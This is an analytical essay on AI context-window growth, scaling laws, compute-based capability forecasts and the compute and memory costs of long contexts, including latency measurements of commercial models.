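In 2023 the blogger Matt Rickard had proposed a much slower rule, modelled on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In *The Context Length Observation*, he compared OpenAI's models from GPT-1 to GPT-4 and concluded that context length had doubled every year on average, but he then stated a rule in which it doubles only every two years. His own figures are consistent with a faster rate than either. Context length doubled four times in the five years from GPT-1 to the first GPT-4,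 but eight times if the count includes the 128,000 tokens that GPT-4 had reached by the time he wrote.

The annual growth rate can be almost anything between 2 and 30, depending on the dates and models:

| Comparison | Period | Windows (tokens) | Growth factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 to first GPT-4 | 2018–2023 | 512 to 8,192 | 1.7 |
| GPT-1 to longest GPT-4 | 2018–2023 | 512 to 128,000 | 3.0 |
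| Claude 2 to Llama 4 Scout | July 2023–April 2025 | 100,000 to 10 million | 14 |
| Ten longest at release | May 2023–June 2025 | fitted line | 30 |
| Claude 2 to longest claimed now | July 2023–December 2026 | 100,000 to 10 million | 3.9 |
| Longest GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra | late 2023–November 2026 | 128,000 to 1.05 million | 2.0 |

The start date explains much of the gap. Epoch AI's line begins just before the jump, after the slow years that Rickard's comparison includes. Rickard's comparison also ends before Gemini reached a million tokens. He looked at only one company, so he missed Claude 2, which had a 100,000-token window several months before GPT-4 reached 128,000.

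OpenAI's context windows have not grown by steady doubling. GPT-4 accepted 128,000 tokens in late 2023, and GPT-4.1 reached 1,047,576 in April 2025, as Willison reported. GPT-5.2, a later flagship, accepted only 400,000, according to AI Central's *The Context Window*, and GPT-5.4 returned to about a million in early 2026. Doubling every year from GPT-4's figure gives about 1 million in late 2026, almost exactly what OpenAI now offers, but it would be generous to call that a successful forecast when growth was so uneven. Rickard's stated rate, a doubling every two years, gives only about 360,000 by the same date.

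### Eighteen months later

Models released after June 2025 had no influence on the fit, so they are a fair test of it. Eighteen months of growth at the fitted rate, or at either end of its interval, would have lengthened the window as follows:

| Growth factor per year | Factor over 18 months | Starting from 1 million | Starting from 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32 | 32 million | 320 million |
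| 30 | 164 | 164 million | 1.6 billion |
| 50 | 354 | 354 million | 3.5 billion |
| What happened | 1 | about 1 million | 10 million |

Most of the main laboratories had a model with a window of about 1 million tokens in mid-2025, so 1 million is a suitable starting point for them. The last column starts from Llama 4 Scout, which had the longest window available at the time. The fitted line had already reached 6 million tokens in June 2025, so extending it would give about 800 million by December 2026.

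The developers' pages confirm that context windows have changed little. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input. Anthropic gives 1 million for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026. The models that followed in November have the same limits. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup that takes its specifications from the vendors, lists 1.05 million for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and 1 million for Claude Fable 5.2, Alibaba's Qwen4-Max and all four Gemini 4 models. NDTV Profit also found the 1 million figure for Gemini 4 Neon in Google's model card. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, gives 1 million for Kimi K3.1 Pro in a statement that The Tribune carried in October.

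Five companies in two countries now have context windows within 5% of the same length. OpenAI's input limit may have fallen by about an eighth since April 2025, if the figure for GPT-4.1 refers to input alone, as Willison's wording suggests.

Anthropic lengthened its context window during the test period. Its models accepted 200,000 tokens in May 2025. Claude Sonnet 4 moved to 1 million later that year, and Claude Opus 4.6 did the same in February 2026. A fivefold increase over eighteen months is about 2.9 times a year, well below the interval. The increase only matched what Google had offered in 2024.

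### Longer windows from smaller companies

Some start-ups advertise context windows of more than a million tokens. The best-known claim came from Subquadratic, a Miami company whose models attend only to selected earlier tokens. It launched in May 2026 with a claimed window of 12 million tokens, the figure in the title of SiliconANGLE's *Subquadratic launches with $29M to bring 12M-token context windows to AI* (2026). A trade-press article reposted on SoylentNews described a beta service with access to the full 12 million tokens and said that a window of 50 million would follow soon.

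The company's own announcement is more cautious. In *Introducing SubQ*, its chief executive, Dangel (2026), calls 12 million tokens a "research result", and the model launched in May was named SubQ 1M-Preview. In December the company released a successor, SubQ Savant, with a window of 4 million tokens (Subquadratic, *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model*, 2026). That is four times the window of the May preview model, but a third of the 12 million tokens reported as a research result.

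Refiant, founded in 2025, claims a longer window for a model that anyone can use. SiliconANGLE's *Refiant goes where rivals only promised with a 10 million-token AI model* (2026) reports that the company's Protea models went live in July with windows of 1, 5 and 10 million tokens and no waiting list. Refiant also says it has run a prototype at 100 million tokens but hasn't worked out how to benchmark it or turn it into a product. Another small company, Mirendil, claimed a 10 million-token window for its model Fern in October.

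The extrapolation fails even if these claims are accepted in full. They match the 10 million tokens of Llama 4 Scout from April 2025, while growth at even the lowest rate in the interval would have produced a window of hundreds of millions. The claims are also more likely to overstate progress than to understate it, because a model may not use its whole window well.

What the failure means for extrapolation in general is less clear. Training compute and window length can both give a straight line on a logarithmic chart, but the compute trend covers many years and many developers, each of which had to buy chips to keep up with it. Window length is partly a product setting, so Google could lengthen its window by a factor of 30 in one release, and could also stop lengthening it.

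### Why the main laboratories stayed near a million

One explanation is that the rapid growth around 2023 was a one-off catch-up. Early windows were short partly because attention over long texts took a lot of compute, and partly because long training texts were scarce. Rickard notes that most documents in Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, have fewer than 2,000 tokens. Several techniques then became available within a few years. Rotary position encoding, which represents each token's position in the text, helped models handle texts longer than those they had trained on. Developers also learned to train a model on short texts first and lengthen its window afterwards, which is how Meta got from Llama 2's 4,000 tokens to Code Llama's 16,000.

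Another of these techniques was FlashAttention, which calculates attention without storing the full table of comparisons between tokens. The memory it needs grows linearly with length, but the number of comparisons still grows faster than that, so Rickard is wrong to say that it made the computation linear. FlashAttention made windows of 100,000 tokens much more practical, but the growth in comparisons still makes windows of 10 million harder.

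A catch-up would explain both why growth was steep and why the laboratories converged. AI Central's *The million token models* counts five frontier models that reached a million tokens in one quarter of early 2026, though one of them, Llama 4 Maverick, dates from April 2025. A catch-up does not explain why they stopped at that length. Google had research results at 10 million tokens in February 2024 and sold a 2-million-token window from that May, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro and all the Gemini 4 models accept 1 million. Since Google has halved the longest window it sells, the lack of a new technique is evidently not the only limit on length.

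An obvious possible explanation is the compute and memory that long contexts require. The article on SoylentNews names the quadratic growth of attention compute as a major reason for the limit. Willison reports Magic's calculation that Llama 3.1 405B would need 638 H100s per user just to hold the KV cache for 100 million tokens. Subquadratic, which offers one of the longest windows, built its models around attention that needs less compute, which also fits this explanation. But Subquadratic says that Savant's compute per token stays the same at any length. If so, attention compute alone can't explain why the company released a 4-million-token window after reporting a result at 12 million.

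Perhaps few customers want longer context windows. The average request on OpenRouter, at about 6,000 tokens, fills less than a hundredth of a million-token window. OpenAI sold GPT-5.2 with 400,000 tokens after GPT-4.1 had offered a million, which suggests that it didn't consider the longer window essential. Yet short requests are weak evidence of low demand, because users also keep requests short when long ones cost more, take longer or give worse answers. The average also obscures the minority who need long inputs. And OpenRouter's data leaves out demand from users who never tried to send such inputs, such as a law firm with millions of tokens of case files.

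Developers may also have decided that they could gain more by using the existing window better. In 2025 Epoch AI found that the length at which models stay accurate was probably growing faster than the window. Anthropic introduced automatic compaction alongside the first Opus model with a million-token window, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 brings one million token context window*. Two months later, AI Central wrote that window size no longer distinguished one model from another. Google has meanwhile extended the output without changing the window. TecAdmin reports that Gemini 4 models normally write up to about 64,000 tokens, but that a slower background mode allows up to 1 million, about sixteen times as many.

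Catch-up probably explains the growth up to 2024 better than it explains the plateau since. Cost, weak demand and a shift of effort towards better use of the window could each explain the plateau, and they fit the record of window sizes about equally well. They also influence one another. For instance, a model that handles long texts poorly reduces demand for long windows, and low demand gives developers little reason to pay for the hardware.

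Other evidence could distinguish between these explanations. If cost is the main limit, the large laboratories should lengthen their windows soon after they adopt a much cheaper form of attention or a much smaller KV cache. If a laboratory cut the cost per token of a long request tenfold and still stopped at a million tokens, that would be strong evidence against the cost explanation. If accuracy is the obstacle, windows should start growing again once models do difficult tasks nearly as well with a million tokens as with ten thousand.

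The AI companies can most easily judge demand for longer windows, because they can count how many sessions reach the limit and trigger compaction. In March 2026, Anthropic also ran something close to an experiment by dropping its surcharge on long requests while OpenAI and Google kept theirs, as Willison noted. If Claude users then sent many more requests above 200,000 tokens, price had been holding them back. A longer window would probably have made little difference if the number of these requests hardly changed. For outsiders, the best indication of demand will be whether customers pay for the multi-million-token windows that Subquadratic and Refiant now offer.

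If the catch-up explanation is right, new techniques should produce sudden jumps in context length at one laboratory, which the others match within a year or two before growth flattens again. Steady tenfold yearly growth at several laboratories at once would count against this explanation.

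## Scaling laws and forecasts by counting tenfold steps

Forecasts of AI capabilities based on growth in compute rely on scaling laws, which describe how well models predict text, not what work they can do. Studies that include context length in these laws have used small models.

### The laws of 2020 and 2022

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with as few as 768 parameters and as many as 1.5 billion, then measured each one's loss on web text it had not seen. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. At a loss of 2, a model typically gives the right token a probability of about 14%. With the best model size for each compute budget C, the loss followed a power law:

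L ∝ C^(−0.050).

Since 10^(−0.050) is 0.89, each tenfold step in compute cut the loss by 11%. The relationship held over eight orders of magnitude in compute with no sign of flattening at the top of that range, though Kaplan and colleagues noted that the curve must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" recommended spending most of a larger compute budget on a larger model. By its estimate, a developer with ten times the compute should use about 5.5 times as many parameters but only 1.8 times as many training tokens. In the years that followed, developers trained very large models on fairly little text. GPT-3 had fewer than two training tokens per parameter, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, had about one.

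For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters. Unlike Kaplan and colleagues, they concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, so ten times the compute calls for about 3.2 times as many of each. They traced much of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how quickly the adjustments to the weights shrink during training. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every run, regardless of length, which made training on less data look less effective than it was. Most of their models were also much smaller.

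DeepMind then tested the new rule by training a new model, Chinchilla, with the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the training text. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a large range of tasks and scored 67.5% on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, which was over 7 points higher than Gopher. A successful prediction about a new and much larger run is better evidence for a formula than a good fit to old runs, which is common.

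Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their runs in a formula for the loss of a model with N parameters after D training tokens:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because nobody can know exactly what a writer will put next. The term with N is the penalty for limited model size, and the term with D is the penalty for limited training. More compute can remove only the loss above E, which is called the reducible loss.

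### What a tenfold step buys

For a fixed training compute of 6 × N × D, the formula gives the lowest loss when N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and D as C^(α/(α+β)). Both penalties then shrink at the same rate:

reducible loss ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β)).

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated exponents of α = 0.339 and β = 0.285, which give a combined exponent of 0.155. Each tenfold step in compute therefore multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.155), or 0.70, a fall of 30%.

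Those exponents were slightly wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the runs from a figure in the original paper by converting each dot's colour back into a loss. The published formula fitted these runs badly and implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, although DeepMind had trained Chinchilla on 20. The original team confirmed that its fitting program had stopped too early. With the refitted values, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, the best ratio is about 20 and each tenfold step cuts the reducible loss by 34%.

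The two fits give nearly the same step size but different floors. The table starts at Chinchilla's compute, about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, and assumes the best split between parameters and tokens under each fit.

| Compute relative to Chinchilla | Total loss, published fit | Total loss, refit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.92 | 1.97 |
| 10 | 1.85 | 1.92 |
| 100 | 1.80 | 1.89 |
| 1,000 | 1.77 | 1.86 |
| 10,000 | 1.75 | 1.85 |
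| Without limit (E) | 1.69 | 1.82 |

The published fit reaches a loss of 1.85 after one tenfold step, while the refit reaches it after four. Part of that gap exists because the two fits already differ at the starting point, but most of it comes from their estimates of E, the irreducible loss, which nobody can observe directly. As the reducible loss shrinks, the forecast depends more on the estimate of E.

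Forecasts also depend on the form of the equation. In the formula above, model size and data contribute separately, but Kaplan and colleagues had also proposed one in which they interact. *Skaling* (2026) compares the separate form with a coupled one on several collections of training runs. On one collection, the two forms had nearly equal errors on the farthest extrapolations when they were fitted to the full set of runs. When they were fitted to only an L-shaped subset, the separate form's error was about six times the coupled form's. Forecasters usually have too few runs, since nobody can afford many large ones.

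A cut of a third is also a best case. Many developers depart from the best ratio of tokens to parameters because a small model with extra training is cheaper to run than a large one. Meta trained the smallest Llama 2 model on about 300 tokens per parameter.

### Why loss does not determine ability

Under the refit, 10,000 times Chinchilla's compute raises the typical probability a model assigns to the right token from about 14% to 16%. It is hard to tell from these probabilities whether a model could find a bug or draft a contract.

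One reason is that the loss is an average over all tokens, and predicting most tokens takes no difficult skill. Gwern Branwen points out in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022) that memorised facts lower the loss a lot, while the ability to reason only rarely helps to predict the next token. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ in how well they reason, and a large gain in reasoning could barely lower the loss.

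Another reason is that many tasks require many correct steps in a row. If a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes the task 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the task 82% of the time. Someone who measured only completed tasks would see a sudden jump, even though the model's accuracy on each step had improved smoothly.

The loss formula also covers only pretraining. It has no term for reinforcement learning, tools, or how long a model reasons before it answers, and those have accounted for much of the recent progress. It doesn't include context length either, and Kaplan and colleagues trained nearly all their models on sequences of 1,024 tokens.

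### Adding context to the law

Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, skipped the loss and fitted task scores directly. Their formula multiplies a term for training compute C by a term for prompt length n:

P = [1 − exp(−A(C/C₀)^α)] × [1 − exp(−B(n/n₀)^β)] × σ(w − n).

P is the score, from 0 to 1, and the constants are all new and fitted separately for each task. The last factor stays near 1 while the prompt fits into the window w and drops to 0 once it doesn't. The paper prints the difference as n − w, which is presumably a mistake because it would have the opposite effect. Because the terms are multiplied, extra context helps little if the model is too weak to use it.

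The team started from Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and made versions with context windows from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. It tested them on arithmetic, common-sense questions and translation into English, with up to 511 worked examples in the prompt. The formula's average error was 1 percentage point for arithmetic, 4 for common sense and under 1 for translation. When the team refitted the formula without prompts above 10,000 tokens, it predicted performance on those longer prompts with errors of 2, 7 and 1 points, respectively.

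The formula's dependence on compute has much weaker support. The two base models differ only twofold in training compute, so the exponent α is estimated from almost no variation. Montgomery and colleagues tried the formula on five other models and reported success across three orders of magnitude, but the compute of those models spans a factor of about 80, which is less than two orders of magnitude. Most errors were below 7 points, but for one small Google model the formula predicted a common sense score that was 26 points too low.

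The fitted constants imply that context beyond 1,000 tokens adds little. For the 7-billion-parameter model on arithmetic, lengthening the prompt from 100 to 1,000 tokens raises the context term from 0.68 to 0.98, and another tenfold step adds less than 0.02. On the other two tasks, the term is also nearly at its maximum by 1,000 tokens. A tenfold increase in training compute, by contrast, would raise the best possible arithmetic score from 13% to 23%, if the compute exponent holds that far. The context result applies to worked examples, where the hundredth repeats much of what the first ten showed. A lawyer's hundredth document may contain something that none of the others do, so the context term may level off much later when a model is reading documents.

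On tests of common sense and translation, the versions with longer windows scored a little lower on prompts of the same length. Montgomery and colleagues blamed the English books they had used to extend the windows.

In *Information Abundance Paradox* (also known as *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*), Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) suspected that when the answer is already in the context, a model can lower its loss by looking it up, so training puts less pressure on it to store the information in its weights. They trained models of 20 million to 750 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of long books, varying only the length of the training window at each size. Scores on language understanding and factual questions peaked at a window of about 2,048 tokens, and prediction of ordinary text was best at about 8,192. Beyond those lengths, performance got worse at every model size,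 even though the longer windows used more compute.

They also fine-tuned larger models, of up to 14 billion parameters, on exam questions preceded by eight documents. The more of these documents came from the question's subject, the better the model later did with helpful documents, and the worse it did with misleading documents or no documents.

The peaks at 2,048 and 8,192 tokens shouldn't be read as limits for commercial models. The largest model in the pretraining experiment used about one ten-millionth of the compute used for Grok 4. The experiment's test questions were short and came with no extra documents, so they measured the harm from a long training window but left out most of its intended uses. Commercial developers also do most of their training on short texts and lengthen the window near the end, which may avoid much of the harm. Still, the experiment is evidence against assuming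 that a longer context can only help, as forecasters usually assume about more compute.

### Forecasts from 2020 to 2024

Lukas Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020) was one of the first careful attempts to predict task performance from loss. Finnveden plotted the benchmark scores OpenAI had published for eight models in the GPT-3 family against each model's loss, then used the 2020 scaling laws to estimate how much compute a lower loss would take. He drew both a straight line and an S-curve through the points. He thought the straight line would probably be too optimistic for scores above 90%, and that the S-curve was more likely to be too pessimistic than too optimistic.

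Performance on most kinds of task had improved at similar rates, but on arithmetic and word unscrambling it had stayed flat and then risen sharply. Finnveden left these two out of his straight-line forecasts. He thought the jumps occurred mainly because the tasks were narrow, so a model that learns the method soon gets nearly every question right.

Finnveden expected that the next hundredfold increase in compute would not be enough to beat many of the benchmarks. GPT-4 arrived in 2023 with about 65 times GPT-3's compute. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the right ending for a short passage, OpenAI reported 95.3%, up from 79.3% for GPT-3 and about as good as people. On WinoGrande, which tests what a pronoun refers to, the score rose from 77.7% to 87.5%, still short of human accuracy. Finnveden was a little too cautious about HellaSwag and right about WinoGrande. Better training methods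 also contributed, so these results don't show the effect of compute alone. His 2023 follow-up had GPT-4's scores on only a few of his benchmarks.

His estimate of the available text held up well. He put Common Crawl at a little over a trillion tokens and thought developers could get at least ten times that much. By 2024 the largest known training sets had 15 trillion tokens.

In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, Kokotajlo (2021) imagined that computers had become a trillion times faster in 2016, so that OpenAI trained GPT-3 with 10³⁵ FLOP instead of 10²³, and asked what people could build with the ideas of 2020. His examples included a single agent trained on a vast range of games and text, a far larger GPT that breaks problems up among copies of itself, an artificial evolution of intelligent creatures, and a detailed simulation of a brain. He thought at least one of these would very probably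 transform the world as much as the industrial revolution did.

The thought experiment has no date, so it can't turn out wrong the way a forecast can. It becomes a forecast when someone spreads the probability over the twelve steps. Suppose there is an 80% chance that twelve steps are enough, and each step is equally likely to be the one that is enough. Grok 4's training compute was 3.7 steps above 10²³ FLOP, so it would have had a 25% chance of being enough. The training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP that Epoch AI considered feasible by 2030 would have a 42% chance.

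The forecast depends on spreading probability evenly across the twelve steps, and the thought experiment offers little support for doing so. Evolving intelligent creatures might take nearly all twelve steps, and its success at 10³⁵ FLOP is no reason to expect much at 10²⁹. A sceptic could accept all of Kokotajlo's examples and still put most of the probability on the last few steps. However, algorithms have improved since 2020, so AI may be further along than the FLOP count suggests.

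Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the best-known forecast of this kind in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He estimated that physical compute and algorithmic efficiency each contribute about half a tenfold step a year. He also included gains from "unhobbling", his word for changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as reasoning step by step, using tools or holding more text in its context. He compared the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 to that from a preschooler to a smart high-schooler, and expected another of that size by 2027. He thought it "strikingly plausible" that models could do the work of an AI researcher by then.

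His compute figures have held up. He forecast growth of half a tenfold step a year, or a factor of 3.2, and compute grew by a factor of about 4.0 a year from GPT-4 to Grok 4. He expected a cluster of about a million H100-equivalents around 2026, and the largest site had 760,000 in May 2026. His efficiency figure matches the lowest published estimate. Much of the gain in context length came before he wrote.

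The claims about ability are harder to score. Aschenbrenner wrote that models would outpace many college graduates by 2025 or 2026, but he didn't name a test, and his predicted date for AI that can do an AI researcher's work hasn't passed yet. His count of tenfold steps is also hard to refute because unhobbling has no unit of measurement. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, so compute growth fell short for that model, but a reader could attribute its better reasoning to unhobbling and leave the total unchanged. The forecast may still prove right, but only partly because of the arithmetic.

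Gwern Branwen, an early advocate of scaling, has graded some of his 2022 forecasts. By his account, he was largely right that neural networks would take over the analysis of tabular data, where older methods had long been strongest. He also expected the largest image models to become robust against images designed to mislead them, which he now calls unproven. His most important mistake was thinking that big companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models. ChatGPT came out a few months later.

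Some forecasters now also use tenfold steps to describe what might happen after AI takes over AI research. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* starts from a median guess of about six tenfold steps of effective compute in the first year after full automation. That number means little without an estimate of how much capability each step adds.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

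The Epoch Capabilities Index can be used to check progress without comparing models to schoolchildren. Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. Old and new models can then be plotted on the same chart even if they were never tested on the same benchmarks.

Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the record score has risen by about 14 points a year, close to an earlier estimate of about 15. Models without reasoning training gained 6 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The faster line fits well, but Epoch AI chose where to split the data after seeing it, and fitted each line only to models that had set a record. Extending the faster line to 1 January 2027 gives 170 points, with a 90% interval of 166 to 176. In mid-August 2026 the record was still the 162.5 points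 that Claude Fable 5 had scored in June, two points below the line but within the interval for that date.

A steady rise of 14 points a year looks like the return on a steady growth in compute. The scores of individual models show that several other things move the index too:

| Comparison | Main difference | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B to Llama 2 70B | about 10 times the training compute | 15 |
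| GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 | less training compute, more reasoning | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-R1 | reasoning training on the same base model | 7 |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.5 Pro | more computation per answer | 3 |

The Llama 2 models come closest to an experiment on compute, because Meta trained them on the same amount of text and varied their size. Their scores suggest a gain of about 15 points per tenfold step in compute, though each score is uncertain by several points either way. If that rate held for frontier models, fivefold yearly growth in training compute would add about 10 points a year. Nobody knows whether it does, and the best models have often not been the largest.

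The other gains in the table would not show up in a count of pretraining compute. DeepSeek released R1 less than four weeks after V3. Five of the thirteen records in the reasoning period belong to "Pro" versions, which use more computation on each answer. When the index began rising faster, going from 6 to 14 points a year, the growth of training compute did not speed up.

To isolate the effect of compute, someone would have to train models of different sizes with the same modern methods, including reinforcement learning, and score them all on the index. Laboratories very likely run such experiments privately. A forecaster with only public data can extend the index's trend by assuming that the mix of causes will keep producing the same total growth. That may work for a year or two, but it can't show what would happen if compute stopped growing.

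### Diminishing returns and chosen benchmarks

Sceptics can argue from the scaling laws themselves, since a power law describes diminishing returns. Under the refit, the first tenfold step beyond Chinchilla lowers the loss by 0.053 and the fourth by only 0.015, although the fourth needs a thousand times as much additional compute. Branwen recalls that many people made a similar complaint about GPT-3, thinking it absurd to train a model more than 100 times larger than GPT-2 for moderate gains on benchmarks.

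Opinion changed within months, once people had used GPT-3. Branwen had argued in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that GPT-3 hadn't run into the diminishing returns that many expected, because new abilities kept appearing. Even if returns per FLOP do diminish, progress per year can stay steady as long as there is enough money to keep increasing compute by a constant factor each year.

I think benchmark selection is the more serious objection. Researchers publish tests that current models find hard but not impossible, so scores nearly always rise over time. Finnveden acknowledged that performance on his tasks improved at similar rates partly for this reason. He also warned that models often solve a benchmark through hidden statistical regularities in the questions, and that designers respond by keeping only questions that a model got wrong, which makes the test less like ordinary work. Combining many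 benchmarks into an index makes it harder to pick a flattering one, but the index will still include few tasks that take weeks, involve other people or have no agreed answer, because these are expensive to grade.

People who knew that selected benchmarks could make progress look faster than it was still mostly underestimated the scores. In 2021 the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt organised a contest in which experienced forecasters predicted the best MMLU score for June 2022. They expected 57%, but Chinchilla reached 67.5% three months before that date. On MATH, a set of competition problems, they expected 13% and Google's Minerva scored 50%. Minerva had extra training on mathematical text and chose the most common answer from many attempts, so compute was again only part of the reason for the result.

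A year later, the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on other forecasting questions, how likely an AI was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The specialists put the probability at 8.6% and the superforecasters at 2.3%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal score in July 2025. These results are a good reason to distrust a panel that expects benchmark scores to level off soon. They are weaker evidence about forecasts of paid work, because every one of these questions had a single answer that was easy to check.

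## What a tenfold longer context costs

With full attention, a tenfold longer input needs ten times the memory and up to a hundred times the computation. Epoch AI's article *Is a compute crunch coming?* has formulas for converting these ratios into gigabytes and seconds. It calculates how fast Kimi K2.6 can run on a GB200 rack, a cabinet of 72 linked Nvidia chips.

### Compute and memory for one request

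Attention comes on top of the 2 FLOP per active parameter that each token needs. In every layer, and in each of the parallel comparisons that engineers call heads, the model does one multiplication and one addition for each number in an earlier token's key and value. A token with L tokens before it therefore needs

attention FLOP = 2 × (dₖ + dᵥ) × L × heads × layers,

where dₖ and dᵥ are the lengths of a key and a value. The average token in a prompt of n tokens has about n/2 tokens before it, so the whole prefill needs

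prefill FLOP ≈ 2 × N × n + (dₖ + dᵥ) × heads × layers × n²,

where N is the number of active parameters.

At 8,000 tokens, passing the tokens through the weights still takes longer than attention. Epoch AI estimates that prefill takes about 1 millisecond on a rack running at peak speed. The weights account for 0.7 milliseconds of that (2 × 32 billion × 8,000 FLOP, at 7.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second), which leaves about 0.3 milliseconds for attention. Attention starts to take longer than the weights at roughly 20,000 tokens, and it makes up 98% of the time at 1 million.

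The formula for memory has no square in it:

KV cache in bytes = numbers stored per token and layer × layers × bytes per number × n.

Kimi K2.6 needs 280 megabytes of memory to hold a context of 8,000 tokens, or 35 kilobytes per token. A GB200 rack has 13.4 terabytes of fast memory, and the model's weights occupy half a terabyte of it.

| Input (tokens) | Prefill time on one rack | KV cache | Requests that fit in one rack |
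|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1 ms | 280 MB | 46,000 |
| 100,000 | 54 ms | 3.5 GB | 3,700 |
| 1 million | 4.6 s | 35 GB | 370 |
| 10 million | 7.6 minutes | 350 GB | 37 |
| 100 million | 13 hours | 3.5 TB | 3 |
| 1 billion | 50 days | 35 TB | none |

Kimi K2.6 accepts only about 256,000 tokens, so the lower rows describe a hypothetical model with the same design and a longer window. The times could be off by a fifth because they start from Epoch AI's rounded figure of 1 millisecond, and real chips are slower than their peak speed. Even so, processing time clearly becomes prohibitive at a shorter context length than memory does. At 100 million tokens, the cache still fits in a rack, but the rack would need half a day to process the prompt.

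Kimi K2.6 already uses little memory for its size. It uses a method called multi-head latent attention, in which each layer stores one short compressed list of numbers per token, from which the model can recover keys and values. The 638 H100s in Magic's calculation for Llama 3.1 405B, at 80 gigabytes each, hold about 51 terabytes, nearly 15 times what Kimi would need for the same 100 million tokens. The compression raises the attention arithmetic in decode three- to fourfold, which Epoch AI considers worthwhile because data transfer is the bottleneck there.

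A long context also makes it harder for users to share a machine. At each decoding step, the chips read the weights once for all users, but they have to read each user's cache separately. With 8,000 tokens each, the caches of about 1,800 users add up to as much data as the weights. With 10 million tokens each, two users are enough. At that length, sharing the weight reads among more users saves little time, and each user added to a rack slows down the others almost in proportion.

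At peak speed, a rack can read its full memory in 23 milliseconds, so each user could get at most 43 tokens per second. Epoch AI estimates that in practice chips reach about 30% of peak speed and lose another 5 milliseconds per step, which leaves about 12 tokens per second. It assumes that the slowest speed users accept is 35 tokens per second. Speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once, can roughly triple the speed to about that level.

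### How long commercial models take

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the designs of their models, but anyone can time how long a model takes to begin its answer. In September 2026 Epoch AI did this for two models from each company, with inputs of about 50,000 to 900,000 tokens. At these lengths, most of the wait is prefill.

The main difficulty was making the servers process the whole prompt each time under similar conditions. Every prompt began with the same text of about 2,050 tokens, which the server had already cached. This made the timings more consistent, perhaps because it sent the requests to the same group of machines. A new 16-digit number followed, so that the server couldn't reuse any of the text after it. The rest was text from Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books, and an instruction to reply only "OK". Epoch AI switched reasoning off and sent 262 requests in rounds.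 Each round included every length once, in random order, so that a busy period wouldn't affect only the long prompts.

It then fitted a curve to each model's waiting time T in seconds, with x as the input length in millions of tokens:

T = α + βx + γx².

Here α is the fixed delay, β measures the part of the delay that grows in proportion to length, and γ measures the part that grows with the square of length. Epoch AI later repeated the test with GPT-6 Astra. The table gives γ, its 95% interval (from a slightly different fit), and the waiting times calculated from the curves.

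| Model | γ (95% interval) | 100,000 tokens | 1 million | 10 million (extrapolated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.0 (6.8 to 9.1) | 1.3 s | 14 s | 860 s |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10.4 (9.0 to 13.0) | 1.9 s | 23 s | 1,160 s |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.6 (8.6 to 16.2) | 3.6 s | 34 s | 1,370 s |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −0.2 (−1.2 to 1.3) | 1.8 s | 13 s | 130 s |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.6 (−6.3 to 9.7) | 3.8 s | 23 s | 220 s |

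The waiting times for the Claude models come from linear fits, since adding a quadratic term did not improve the fit. Waiting times for all three OpenAI models show clear quadratic growth. For the GPT-5.6 and Claude models, Epoch AI also tried two other ways of separating the model's own speed from random server delays, and still found this difference.

The result for Sonnet 5 is much firmer than the one for Opus 5. Opus 5's timings were so noisy that its interval for γ includes Terra's value of 8.0, which means Opus 5 could slow down as sharply as Terra. Epoch AI calls the evidence on Opus 5's curvature inconclusive.

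Epoch AI describes its extrapolation to 10 million tokens as a stress test and warns that models or servers could behave differently beyond the measured range. The range of possible values is also wider than the last column suggests, because a quadratic term too small to detect at 1 million tokens can add substantially to the wait at 10 million. At x = 10, that term is 100 × γ, so a γ of 1.3, at the upper end of Sonnet 5's interval, would make it 130 seconds and double the wait.

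Terra starts its answer sooner than Claude Sonnet 5 at every tested length up to about 900,000 tokens, because its delay, despite having a quadratic term, starts from a much lower base. Sonnet 5's near-linear growth would make it faster only with context windows longer than either company sells yet.

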